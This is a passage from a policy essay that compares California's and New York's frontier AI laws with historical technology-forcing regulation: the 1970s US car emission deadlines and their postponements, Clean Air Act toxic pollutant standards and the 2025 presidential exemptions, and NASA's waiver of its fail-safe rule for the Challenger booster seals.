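An auditor can tell the board whether the company follows its controls, and a board committee can question a chief executive who wants to release a model too soon. Either could prevent a bad decision, but neither sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so the auditor may have to judge the company against standards the company wrote itself. The accord also brings back, as a voluntary commitment, the independent audits that New York had removed from its law months earlier. Six companies agreed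 to something similar once it was voluntary, so it is hard to argue that the audits were impossible.

### Whether anyone could have complied

The developers' case is strongest against the early drafts of SB 1047. No company could have met the requirement to determine a model's capabilities before training it. The "reasonable assurance" standard was also risky for companies, because a court might have interpreted it strictly, and Greenblatt's forecast suggests that developers would struggle to produce strong assurance for very advanced systems. Legislators had good reason to change both provisions.

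However, they had changed both by the end of August 2024, and the remaining bar on release did not require a developer to prove its model safe. In a civil case, the attorney general would normally have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. But the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not have been sure in advance that a court would agree with its judgement. Doctors and car makers face similar uncertainty under negligence law, although they have far more experience of what goes wrong. The Assembly committee described the bar as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" and thought it would apply only in extreme cases.

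Critics of the later laws are right that legislators removed the part that could have stopped a release. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a model because it was too dangerous, while SB 53 lets him seek a penalty if a company breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them. If SB 1047 had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a court could have considered whether the danger remaining after safeguards was unreasonable. The main question under SB 53 would be whether OpenAI had followed its published framework.

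The lost power was probably less effective than it sounds. SB 1047 gave developers 30 days after releasing a model to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, including an assessment of the harm the model could cause. OpenAI rated Astra Critical only two days before it began releasing the model. Unless an employee or an earlier incident had alerted the attorney general, he might have learned of the danger only after customers were using the model. He could still have asked a court to order its withdrawal, though a court cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. The threat of such an order might have made companies more careful.

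### What negligence law still requires

General law still imposes some duty to prevent harm. SB 53 preserves every other legal obligation, so a developer that publishes a plan and follows it can still be liable for negligence. People injured by an AI-assisted attack could sue the developer and argue that it failed to take reasonable care. The legislature also included a finding that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding creates no duty by itself, but a lawyer could cite it.

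Published frameworks might help such a claim. If four companies test their models for a particular danger and a fifth does not, the injured people can cite the four companies' frameworks to argue that the fifth fell below normal practice. They can also cite a company's own framework if the company ignored a risk described in it. But frameworks can help the defence too, because a company that did what its rivals did can argue that it behaved reasonably.

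Claimants would have trouble proving that the developer caused the harm, particularly if a criminal had deliberately misused the model. SB 1047 would have made causation easier to prove. In its August letter, Anthropic said the bill's main benefits included clarifying how developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and linking their liability to the quality of their protocols. New York's amended act explicitly lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm, and gives injured people no right to sue under it.

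Negligence law also works mainly through compensation after an injury. This is reasonable for harms a company can afford to pay for. But a company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

A court can sometimes act before harm occurs. Calvin noted in 2024 that existing California law already allowed injunctions against wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and asked for court-ordered changes at the company. The case may show whether a judge will impose safeguards on a developer when the state's AI law does not specify how safe a model has to be.

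## US car emission limits, 1970 to 1981: postponed, partly relaxed, then met

Unlike California's AI law, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 specified how clean new cars had to be and by when, although no company could yet build such a car. Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, calls the act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. Congress required new cars to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide from the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide from 1976. This meant at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

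### Why Congress went beyond existing technology

Under federal laws of 1965 and 1967, the government based emission limits on what was already feasible, so carmakers had little reason to develop better technology. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary testified that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the companies settled. Late that year the industry accepted a White House goal of clean cars by 1980, which Congress then moved up to 1975.

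Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production and was "a threat to the entire American economy". The manufacturers' association told the Senate that companies would have to shut down. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes both warnings. The site collects such warnings to discredit them, but the carmakers had reason to worry because the act in theory allowed the government to keep every car that failed the emissions test off the market.

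Hardly anyone believed it would do so. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, said during the debate that Congress would step in if a shutdown were near. The carmakers therefore knew from the start that the deadline could be postponed, but not for how long or what they would have to show to get a postponement.

### The conditions for an extra year

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, could suspend the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for one year. Its administrator first had to make four findings:

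- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The company applying had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available soon enough.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other evidence, had not indicated that the technology was available.

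A company that wanted more time therefore had to prove that it lacked the means to meet the limits, and even that was not enough if it had not tried or if the public would be better off without the delay.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied for a postponement in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, had 60 days to decide, and he refused all five on 12 May. The raw test results supported the companies' case. Of the 500 cars on which they and their suppliers had submitted data, only one met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles for which a car had to stay clean. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a unit in the exhaust system that turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide.

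The EPA instead predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor". For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used an average factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass with 0.24 grams under the EPA's factor and fail with 0.75 grams under the Academy's. GM had done little testing of the best type of catalyst, so the EPA calculated how GM cars without converters would perform with a catalyst tested mainly on Fords.

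### The court compares two mistakes

Four of the companies appealed, and a federal court ruled on 10 February 1973. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) rejected their broadest argument, that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. The EPA could count improvements that engineers would probably make before production began. But he found that the companies had met their burden of proof by submitting tests in which their cars failed to meet the limits. The EPA then had to show that its prediction that the cars would meet them was reliable, and it had not.

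Leventhal divided the burden this way by asking which mistake would be worse. If the EPA wrongly granted a suspension, the environmental harm would be "relatively modest", because 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If it wrongly refused, carmakers might have to cut production, and about one American job in seven depended on car production. Strict limits could also make the air dirtier for a while if drivers kept their old cars because new ones were expensive or ran badly.

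An EPA official, George Allen, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was the safer mistake, because the agency could later relax the limit but could hardly withdraw a suspension that companies had relied on. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would hurt the company that had prepared, which an early suspension would avoid. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limit and the EPA then loosened it because GM was not ready, Ford would be selling cars that performed worse than GM's.

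He also thought that a narrow "safety valve" made it easier to enforce a strict rule, and he stressed that his reasoning did not support further suspensions. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges were competent to assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to open its methods to challenge before it decided.

### A suspension with conditions

The court sent the case back to Ruckelshaus, who granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. His ruling, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), describes rapid progress since his refusal. Of the six latest GM test cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits at the end and two more almost did. On a deliberately cautious estimate, GM could get at least 93 percent of its sales certified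 under the original limits, Ford 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester 26 percent each, and Chrysler none. The industry average was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus considered too low to meet the basic demand for cars.

Ruckelshaus's decisive reason was the difficulty of mass production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and had never made them in large numbers. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, but two suppliers of catalysts or their components gave the same warning, even though a delay would cost them sales. The main objection had changed since 1972, from doubt that anyone could build a clean enough car to doubt that factories could make millions of them fast enough. An extra year would help much more with the production problem.

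Ruckelshaus also set interim limits for the year of the postponement. California's limits would require catalysts on all new passenger cars sold there, about a tenth of national sales, so that each company would learn to produce them. Most models could meet the limits for other states without catalysts, but those limits still roughly halved the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide allowed in 1974.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
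|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled car | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits under the 1970 act | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Limits after the 1977 amendments | 0.41 (1980) | 3.4 (1981) | 1.0 (1981) |

The good-faith condition was much harder to apply. Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control, per dollar of sales, as GM and Ford. In September 1972 it had committed to a catalyst supplier without ever testing that supplier's catalyst of the chosen type on a car, and had passed over the company whose catalysts had done best in its tests. Ruckelshaus found that price was a dominant influence on the choice, which saved about $5 per car. He nevertheless concluded, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the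 condition. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975, and he was unwilling to impose that on its workers and suppliers unless he was very certain.

Congress had included the condition so that companies could not gain time by neglecting the work. But the only penalty was so severe that the EPA could hardly use it against a large employer, and Chrysler received the same extra year as GM.

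### Further delays

In June 1973 the EPA's acting head, Robert Fri, told two senators it was now clear that carmakers could meet the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Muskie (1973), in *The 1970 Clean Air Act*, noted that the industry had denied this in both 1972 and 1973. The industry was now saying it could not meet the nitrogen oxide limit either, and it received a postponement of that limit too.

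The oil embargo that began in October 1973 gave the carmakers a new argument, that cleaner cars would burn more fuel. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974. By March 1975 the law required carmakers to meet the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1977 and on nitrogen oxides by 1978, and the companies were asking the EPA for another year. The journalist Constance Holden reported in *Science* that they really wanted a five-year freeze at the interim levels (article reprinted in Muskie's 1975 statement to the Senate, *Clean Air Act*). President Gerald Ford had offered a freeze at the somewhat stricter Californian levels for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide if the carmakers promised to make their 1980 cars 40 percent more fuel-efficient than those of 1974. The 1975 models had already achieved most of that improvement.

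The fuel argument was weak. The EPA saw no inherent relationship between emission limits and fuel economy, which depended mostly on a car's weight. Catalysts had saved fuel, because engineers no longer had to detune the engine to keep the exhaust clean. The EPA granted the extra year anyway, and cities complained that they still had to meet their own clean-air deadlines.

In 1977 Congress set new deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which reduced the required cut from 90 percent to about 75 percent.

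Nitrogen oxides were a harder technical problem. The first catalysts worked by adding oxygen to the exhaust, which does not remove them. A three-way catalyst can treat all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns very close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel, so the car needs an oxygen sensor to control the mixture. In 1975 the three-way catalyst did not look likely to reach 0.4 grams. Only a pair of catalysts in series did, and that used more fuel. By loosening the limit, Congress let carmakers adopt the three-way catalyst, and almost all of them did so by 1981. Within a few years of the amendments, some three-way systems could meet even the original limit.

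### The predicted shutdown

In 1972 Ernest Starkman of GM warned that production would shut down if the company had to put catalysts on its whole range. Production continued, and in the 1975 model year GM fitted catalysts to 85 percent of its cars, far more than the interim limits required. According to Muskie's reprint, "it loves them". Holden added that GM had called this widespread use "out of the question" in 1973. That is a little unfair, because GM had offered at the March 1973 hearings to start with California and had objected to fitting catalysts across the whole country at once.

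The forecasts from 1970 are harder to judge, because the limits they concerned did not take effect on schedule. If Congress had kept the 1975 deadline, Chrysler might really have had nothing to sell. The record does disprove the claim that the technology was out of reach. By April 1973, Honda had an engine that met the 1975 hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits "with ease" and without a catalyst, although American companies would have needed more than five years to convert their factories to build it.

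Congress also restored the original nitrogen oxide limit. In 1990 it required a further 60 percent cut by 1994, eighteen years after the first deadline, which lowered the limit from 1.0 grams to 0.4. EP Online's *Converting the masses* (1999) lists the 0.4 gram limit among those then in force and describes new cars as 97 percent cleaner than those of 1970. But it adds that the average American was driving twice as far, so the air had improved less than the cars. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) puts the improvement in cars at 99 percent and credits the catalytic converter.

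### What the delays cost and bought

A car at the national interim limits could emit nearly four times as much hydrocarbon and more than four times as much carbon monoxide as the original act allowed. The extra carbon monoxide comes to 116 kilograms over 10,000 miles. Ten million such cars, about one year's sales, could emit an extra 1.16 million tonnes a year if each were driven that far annually. This is an upper bound, because many cars with catalysts emitted less than the interim limits allowed. But Americans replaced only about a tenth of their cars each year, so the effect of each postponement lasted about a decade.

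Leventhal considered the harm from a suspension modest, and for a single year he was probably right. Ruckelshaus's staff expected his interim limits to make no measurable difference to smog in 21 of the 26 regions with the worst hydrocarbon problems, but they expected the same for carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25. They assumed that carmakers would meet the original limits in 1976, but the companies got until 1980 and 1981. A regulator who weighs one more year of dirty air against the risk of a shutdown may choose delay every time, without ever considering whether five or six years would be acceptable.

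The first delay was the most useful. It gave factories time to learn a new process, reduced a risk that independent suppliers had confirmed, and still brought a large cut in pollution. The case for the later hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide delays was much weaker, because the EPA had considered those limits technically feasible since 1973. For nitrogen oxides, the extra years helped the industry find a cheaper solution, although firmer pressure might have produced it sooner.

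Repeated delay also changes what companies expect. The EPA could refuse a suspension only if the industry as a whole could supply enough cars, so a company that fell behind made relief more likely for everyone, including itself. Chrysler's record shows that a company risked little by spending less, but not that the others deliberately held back. Ford and GM invested heavily, and GM installed catalysts that the interim limits did not require.

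Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, credit the way the government carried out the policy. They compare the emission limits with a 1969 federal mandate that applied to the same companies but took nearly 20 years to make airbags compulsory. They attribute the difference to politics and regulation, not to airbags being more complex or expensive. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the argument, the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to delay its limits, while the airbag regulator could postpone its own rule.

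The EPA granted some of the delays itself, but only one year at a time, after a public hearing and four findings. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies these hearings as a way for regulators to produce knowledge. In 1973 the EPA subpoenaed six volumes of documents from Chrysler, and outsiders learned how the company had chosen its catalysts. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" and overlook how closely carmakers and their suppliers had to work together. With only two cases to compare, either explanation could be right, or both. But the airbag mandate shows that setting a standard ahead of the technology was not enough by itself to make these companies adopt the missing technology.

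## Toxic air pollutants in the United States: from a health limit to best practice and exemptions

The 1970 amendments that set the car limits also covered factories that release hazardous air pollutants, meaning those likely to cause deaths or serious illness. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act required the EPA to list these pollutants and limit emissions of each one. Congress gave carmakers limits in grams per mile, but for factories it required only that each limit provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health".

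The phrase was hard to apply to substances that cause cancer, because scientists could not identify a dose that was certainly harmless. If every dose carries some risk, only zero emissions are completely safe, and a plant that cannot reach zero has to close. Judge Robert Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, observed that every pollutant the EPA had listed or intended to list, except mercury, was a carcinogen with no known safe level. In 1979 the EPA had concluded that a zero limit for all such substances would end the generation of electricity from coal or nuclear power, steelmaking, the smelting of almost any metal, and the refining and sale of petrol.

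### Why the EPA listed so few substances

Congress let the EPA decide which substances to list, but required it to regulate each one within a fixed period after listing. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, blames this combination for the lack of results. Listing a substance committed the EPA to writing a very strict rule on a short deadline, and that rule might close an industry. The EPA could avoid this by not listing the substance.

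By 1986 the EPA had listed eight substances, including asbestos, benzene and mercury. In two decades it set standards for only seven of them (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). It never issued limits for the eighth, the fumes from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking.

Environmental groups were willing to give up the strictest reading of the law to end this paralysis. According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, they sought a long list of likely carcinogens and offered in exchange to accept limits based on the best available technology.

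### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, was one of the seven. It is a strong carcinogen, and about twenty years can pass between exposure and disease, so researchers could not establish a safe level of exposure. When the EPA proposed a limit in late 1975, it considered two readings of section 112. Under the first, it would ban all emissions, which might close the whole industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". It chose the second, under which it would require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available equipment. It would apply this reading if a ban would cause widespread closures at a cost grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

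The EPA issued the standard in October 1976 and expected it to cut emissions by 95 percent. It estimated that among the 4.6 million people living around uncontrolled plants, each year of exposure caused between less than one and twenty cases of cancer. If cases fell in proportion to emissions, at most about one a year would remain. The EPA never said whether this remaining risk was acceptable or how it related to an ample margin of safety.

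The Environmental Defense Fund sued because the EPA had considered cost and technology although the law mentioned only health. The EPA settled by agreeing to propose stricter limits, and in 1977 it proposed lowering one limit from 10 parts per million to 5, with zero as an eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years. In January 1985 it withdrew the proposal, saying that some costs were unreasonable and that no technology had been shown to do consistently and significantly better than the existing standard required.

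### The court puts health first

Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), challenged the withdrawal, arguing that the EPA had to set a limit of zero whenever the agency could not identify a safe level. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA in November 1986 (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The full court reheard the case and reversed the result in July 1987, but it did not accept NRDC's argument.

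Bork, who wrote the opinion, gave several reasons why the law did not require zero emissions. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, since people do not call driving unsafe merely because some drivers die. Congress had dropped Senate text that would have banned emissions of a hazardous substance unless the evidence showed them to be harmless. Congress also could have written an absolute ban, as it had in 1958 with the Delaney clause on food additives that cause cancer. Finally, Bork thought Congress could not have meant to shut down entire industries without discussing it. The best evidence against his reading was a summary attached to a speech by Senator Muskie, according to which a plant might have to close if no controls existed. Bork took this to mean that closures could happen in some cases, but were not required whenever the science was uncertain.

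The court also rejected the EPA's position. At the hearing, a judge asked the agency's lawyer about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer replied that the EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth. People breathing 99 parts per million would almost certainly still be harmed. Bork concluded that the EPA had asked what was feasible instead of what was safe.

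He required the EPA to decide in two steps. It first had to determine an acceptable level of risk from the health evidence, without considering cost or technology. If no level was acceptable, the limit had to be zero. The EPA then had to add the ample margin, and could consider cost and technology in setting a lower limit.

The EPA may set a limit stricter than the acceptably safe level when that is feasible, but it may not set a looser one because the safe level is infeasible. Suppose it decides that emissions of 8 units are acceptably safe. If the best equipment can reduce emissions to 3 units at a reasonable price, the EPA may require 3. If the best equipment can reduce them only to 10, the limit must still be 8 or lower, and plants have to find better equipment or close.

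The test still depended on an acceptable level of risk, which Bork left to the EPA's expert judgement. Travis (1988) reports that the EPA proposed four different values for an acceptable risk from benzene, the first carcinogen it regulated after the ruling. The EPA could now choose a number and so meet a duty that had seemed impossible. Unlike the AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the EPA had to defend its choice on health grounds, and opponents could challenge it in court.

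### Copying the best plants

Congress replaced this system in 1990. It listed the pollutants itself, and Wichers and colleagues count more than 100 substances. The EPA no longer had to establish how dangerous each pollutant was before acting. It had to set standards for every category of industrial facility that emits major amounts of them.

The new limits are based on what existing plants achieve. In a category with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing ones must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. If an industry has 50 plants, the EPA averages the emissions of the cleanest six and requires the other 44 to match that average. New plants have to match the best similar plant in operation. These requirements are minimums, and the EPA may set stricter limits after considering cost.

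This solved the problem that had stopped the EPA before 1990. A company can hardly claim that a limit is technically impossible if several of its competitors already meet it, though copying them may be expensive. But the limits depend on the industry's current practice, so if even the cleanest plants emit dangerous amounts, a limit set at their average will allow dangerous emissions.

Congress therefore kept the old health standard as a second stage. Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, the EPA must examine the remaining risk and tighten the limit if that is needed to provide an ample margin of safety. It must also review the available controls periodically. In 2024 these reviews led to stricter rules for several industries. One reason was new evidence on ethylene oxide, a gas used in making plastics and sterilising medical devices. Lipton and Joselow (2026) report in *How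 Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* that EPA researchers had concluded the gas was 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as they had previously thought.

The EPA estimated that its 2024 rule for chemical plants would remove more than 6,200 tons of toxic pollution and reduce the cancer risk in nearby communities by 96 percent, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*. These forecasts come from the agency that wrote the rule, but they suggest that technology-based limits had left much of the danger in place and that better controls were available.

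### Was the original standard only symbolic?

The legal scholar John Dwyer used the original section 112 as his main example in the 1990 article *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation*. In Giovinazzo's summary, Dwyer charged that such laws set the lofty goal of an environment without risk but do not explain how to reach it. Dwyer thought legislators benefit because they can take credit for refusing to trade lives for money, while an agency or a court has to decide how much risk people must accept. The agency then delays, because it will be attacked for closing factories if it obeys the text and for breaking the law if it does not.

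The record before 1990 supports much of this. A strict standard for a few substances can also protect people less than a moderate standard for many. If ten pollutants each cause ten deaths a year, eliminating one saves ten lives a year, while halving all ten saves fifty.

One argument for the original text is that it kept health as the measure by which others could judge the EPA. The Environmental Defense Fund used it to obtain a promise of stricter limits in 1977, and NRDC used it to win in court in 1987. If Congress had asked only for the best available technology from the start, the EPA's lawyer could easily have defended a limit of 99 parts per million. Congress also chose to keep the phrase in 1990.

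But neither victory quickly made the air cleaner. The 1977 promise led to a proposal that the EPA abandoned, and the 1987 ruling only required the agency to reconsider. The 95 percent cut in vinyl chloride came from the technology-based standard that the EPA had adopted without clear legal authority. The health standard worked better after 1990, once it was no longer the only basis for regulation and the EPA could use it to correct limits already in force.

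### The presidential exemption

Section 112(i)(4) lets the President exempt a plant from a toxic air standard for up to two years at a time. He must determine both that the technology to implement the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The power has existed since 1970, but no president had used it before 2025.

By then the chemical industry had largely failed to stop the 2024 rules. Lipton and Joselow report that it had pleaded with officials, filed lawsuits and appealed to Congress, and that officials and courts had mostly rejected its complaints about cost and overreach. In March 2025 the EPA, now under the second Trump administration, announced that it would reconsider the rules. It also opened an email inbox where companies could request a presidential exemption in the meantime. Truthout's *New Lawsuit Challenges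 Trump’s Exemptions for Polluters* (2026) reports that companies had about three weeks to apply and that hundreds did.

President Trump granted the first exemptions in April 2025. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer who is suing over them, describes how they spread across six industries.

| Industry | Date of exemption | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | April and July 2025 | 71 plants, about a third of the industry |
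| Chemical plants | July 2025 and July 2026 | 70 plants |
| Commercial sterilisers | July 2025 | About 40 of 90 plants |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | July 2025 | The entire industry |
| Copper smelters | October 2025 | One of the two in operation |
| Coke ovens | November 2025 | The entire industry, nearly a dozen plants |

By October 2026, Lipton and Joselow had counted 202 exempted facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, with about 3.3 million people living within three miles of at least one of them. The coke ovens, which were on the EPA's list before 1990 but had no standard, were exempt from the latest standard.

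### Whether the technology was missing

Each proclamation is little more than a page long, according to Just Security, and declares in almost the same words that the necessary technology is not available. The proclamations add that it "does not exist in a commercially viable form" sufficient for compliance. This wording changes the legal test, which is whether the technology is available. A company could call equipment commercially unviable because it is expensive.

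Public evidence suggests that many of the plants already had access to the technology they needed. Some coal plants and sterilisers received exemptions even though they had reported emissions data showing that they could already comply with the new rules. Truthout reports that many sterilisers were already installing controls. Many of the requirements for chemical plants and coke ovens are for practices such as regular leak checks, which need little new technology. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later the President determined that the technology they needed did not exist.

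Much of this comes from one side in a lawsuit, but Lipton and Joselow reached a similar conclusion from more than 10,000 pages of government documents. They found that the equipment was readily accessible and that companies had given little detail to support their national security claims.

The administration's reply is mostly about cost and risk. KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026) reports the White House's view that the 2024 rules ignored practical problems and could have forced plants to close or make huge investments that might not have met the limits anyway. The utility Ameren, which runs Missouri's largest coal plant, at Labadie, said the exemption had protected its customers from "significant expenditures". It added that the older rules, which it still follows, had already reduced mercury emissions nationwide. But in 2024 only four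 other American power plants emitted more mercury than Labadie.

Some plants may have had real trouble complying in time, and two more years could have been reasonable for them. The proclamations don't identify these plants or explain what each one lacked. When carmakers asked for an extra year in 1972 and 1973, they had to submit test results and defend them at public hearings. The President instead made the same finding for whole industries, including plants that apparently had the technology.

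Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025) explains that the taconite proclamation justified relief as a way to sustain American steel capacity. Steel may well matter to national defence, but that does not show that a taconite plant cannot control its mercury emissions.

### From temporary relief to repeal

A two-year exemption should give a plant time to install the pollution controls it lacks. The Labadie plant would have faced stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from 2027, and its exemption moved the date to July 2029. The EPA then repealed the 2024 mercury rule, so the plant no longer has to prepare for those limits. Ameren said the spending it avoided "ultimately proved unnecessary", but only because the government withdrew the requirement.

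The chemical plants may follow the same path. Gardiner (2026), in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*, reports that the administration is working to rewrite the rule for these plants while the exemptions are in effect. According to Lipton and Joselow, the exemptions gave the President time to appoint former industry lobbyists to the EPA, who then began weakening the rules. One of them, Aaron Szabo, a former lobbyist for medical device makers, became head of the EPA's air office and helped handle the exemption requests.

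This sequence gives companies a reason not to install controls even if they can afford them. A company that spent money to comply on time may gain nothing over a rival that emailed a request for an exemption, and will have higher costs if the rule disappears. Judge Leventhal had worried about the same effect in the car case.

### The lawsuits

NRDC and its allies have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington, covering every exempted industry except copper smelting. Twelve groups filed the first, over coal plants, on 12 June 2025. Suits over chemical plants and coke ovens followed later that year, and suits over sterilisers and taconite followed in early 2026. All five make essentially the same claim, that the President exceeded his authority because the technology needed to comply exists.

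The government has so far tried to keep the court from examining that claim. In January 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss the chemical case, arguing that the groups had not shown an injury from every exempted plant, as Law360's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services et al v. Donald Trump et al* reports. It also argues that courts may not review the President's determinations. On this view, he can satisfy both conditions in section 112(i)(4) just by stating that they are met.

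The groups answer that a limit set by Congress is meaningless if nobody can enforce it. But James Pew, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, conceded in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles* that it was hard to know what to expect in court because no president had used such a power before.

A September 2026 ruling on a different law may help them. CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington struck down the Energy Department's emergency orders for the plant because there was no real emergency. The judges checked whether the statute's condition had been met. But those orders came from a department, and courts are often more reluctant to question a finding that Congress assigned to the President personally.

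News coverage up to autumn 2026 mentions no decision on whether any of the exemptions is lawful. A decision may come too late to matter for the coal plants, because cancelling their exemption would not bring back the mercury rule. The Sierra Club, another environmental group, is suing over the weakened mercury limits.

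## The space shuttle's booster seals: a safety rule waived from inside

The President exempted the chemical plants from a rule that another part of government had written, but NASA wrote its own safety rules for the space shuttle, judged whether its hardware met them, and waived them when it did not. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. All seven crew members died. NASA had known for four years that hot gas could damage these seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the seals' history in its 1986 report.

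### A joint that opened under pressure

Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with fuel. At every joint between segments, two rubber rings, called O-rings, kept the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to hold. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

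NASA also had a written requirement, dated June 1977, that nearly every shuttle system be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still succeed after a failure in that system. A joint that depended on a single ring would not meet this requirement.

In a test that year, Thiokol pumped water into a casing at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close it. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that making no change was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. In January 1979 his branch chief signed a memo, which Ray had written, calling Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memo. NASA adopted larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten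 the fit, but kept the joint.

A better joint was possible. Thiokol listed 43 ideas in August 1985, though one of its engineers warned that some of the best would take several years to introduce. NASA could not meet its own requirement while flying the boosters it had, but it could have met it by grounding the shuttle until a better joint was ready.

### Waiving the backup

In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a critical part with a backup, but noted in the same entry that the second ring lost compression once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, and might not seal again. Further tests convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring was not a reliable backup, and on 17 December 1982 they moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The Commission explains that a part went into this category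 if it did not meet the fail-safe requirement, and could then fly only with a waiver.

A Thiokol engineer had already written the justification for continuing to fly. He cited the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had a good record with only one ring in each joint. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep the main force of the gas off the ring, while the shuttle's joint had only putty in front of its rings. He also argued that the second ring would stay in place, which contradicted the new classification.

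NASA headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials said the agency did so to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied any connection. He recalled that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

Many managers continued to believe in the backup. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, thought it would be missing only if the parts fit together unusually badly. In February 1985, the top-level preflight review accepted damage to the first ring partly because of "redundancy", even though NASA had waived its rule almost two years earlier because it could not count on that redundancy.

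### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

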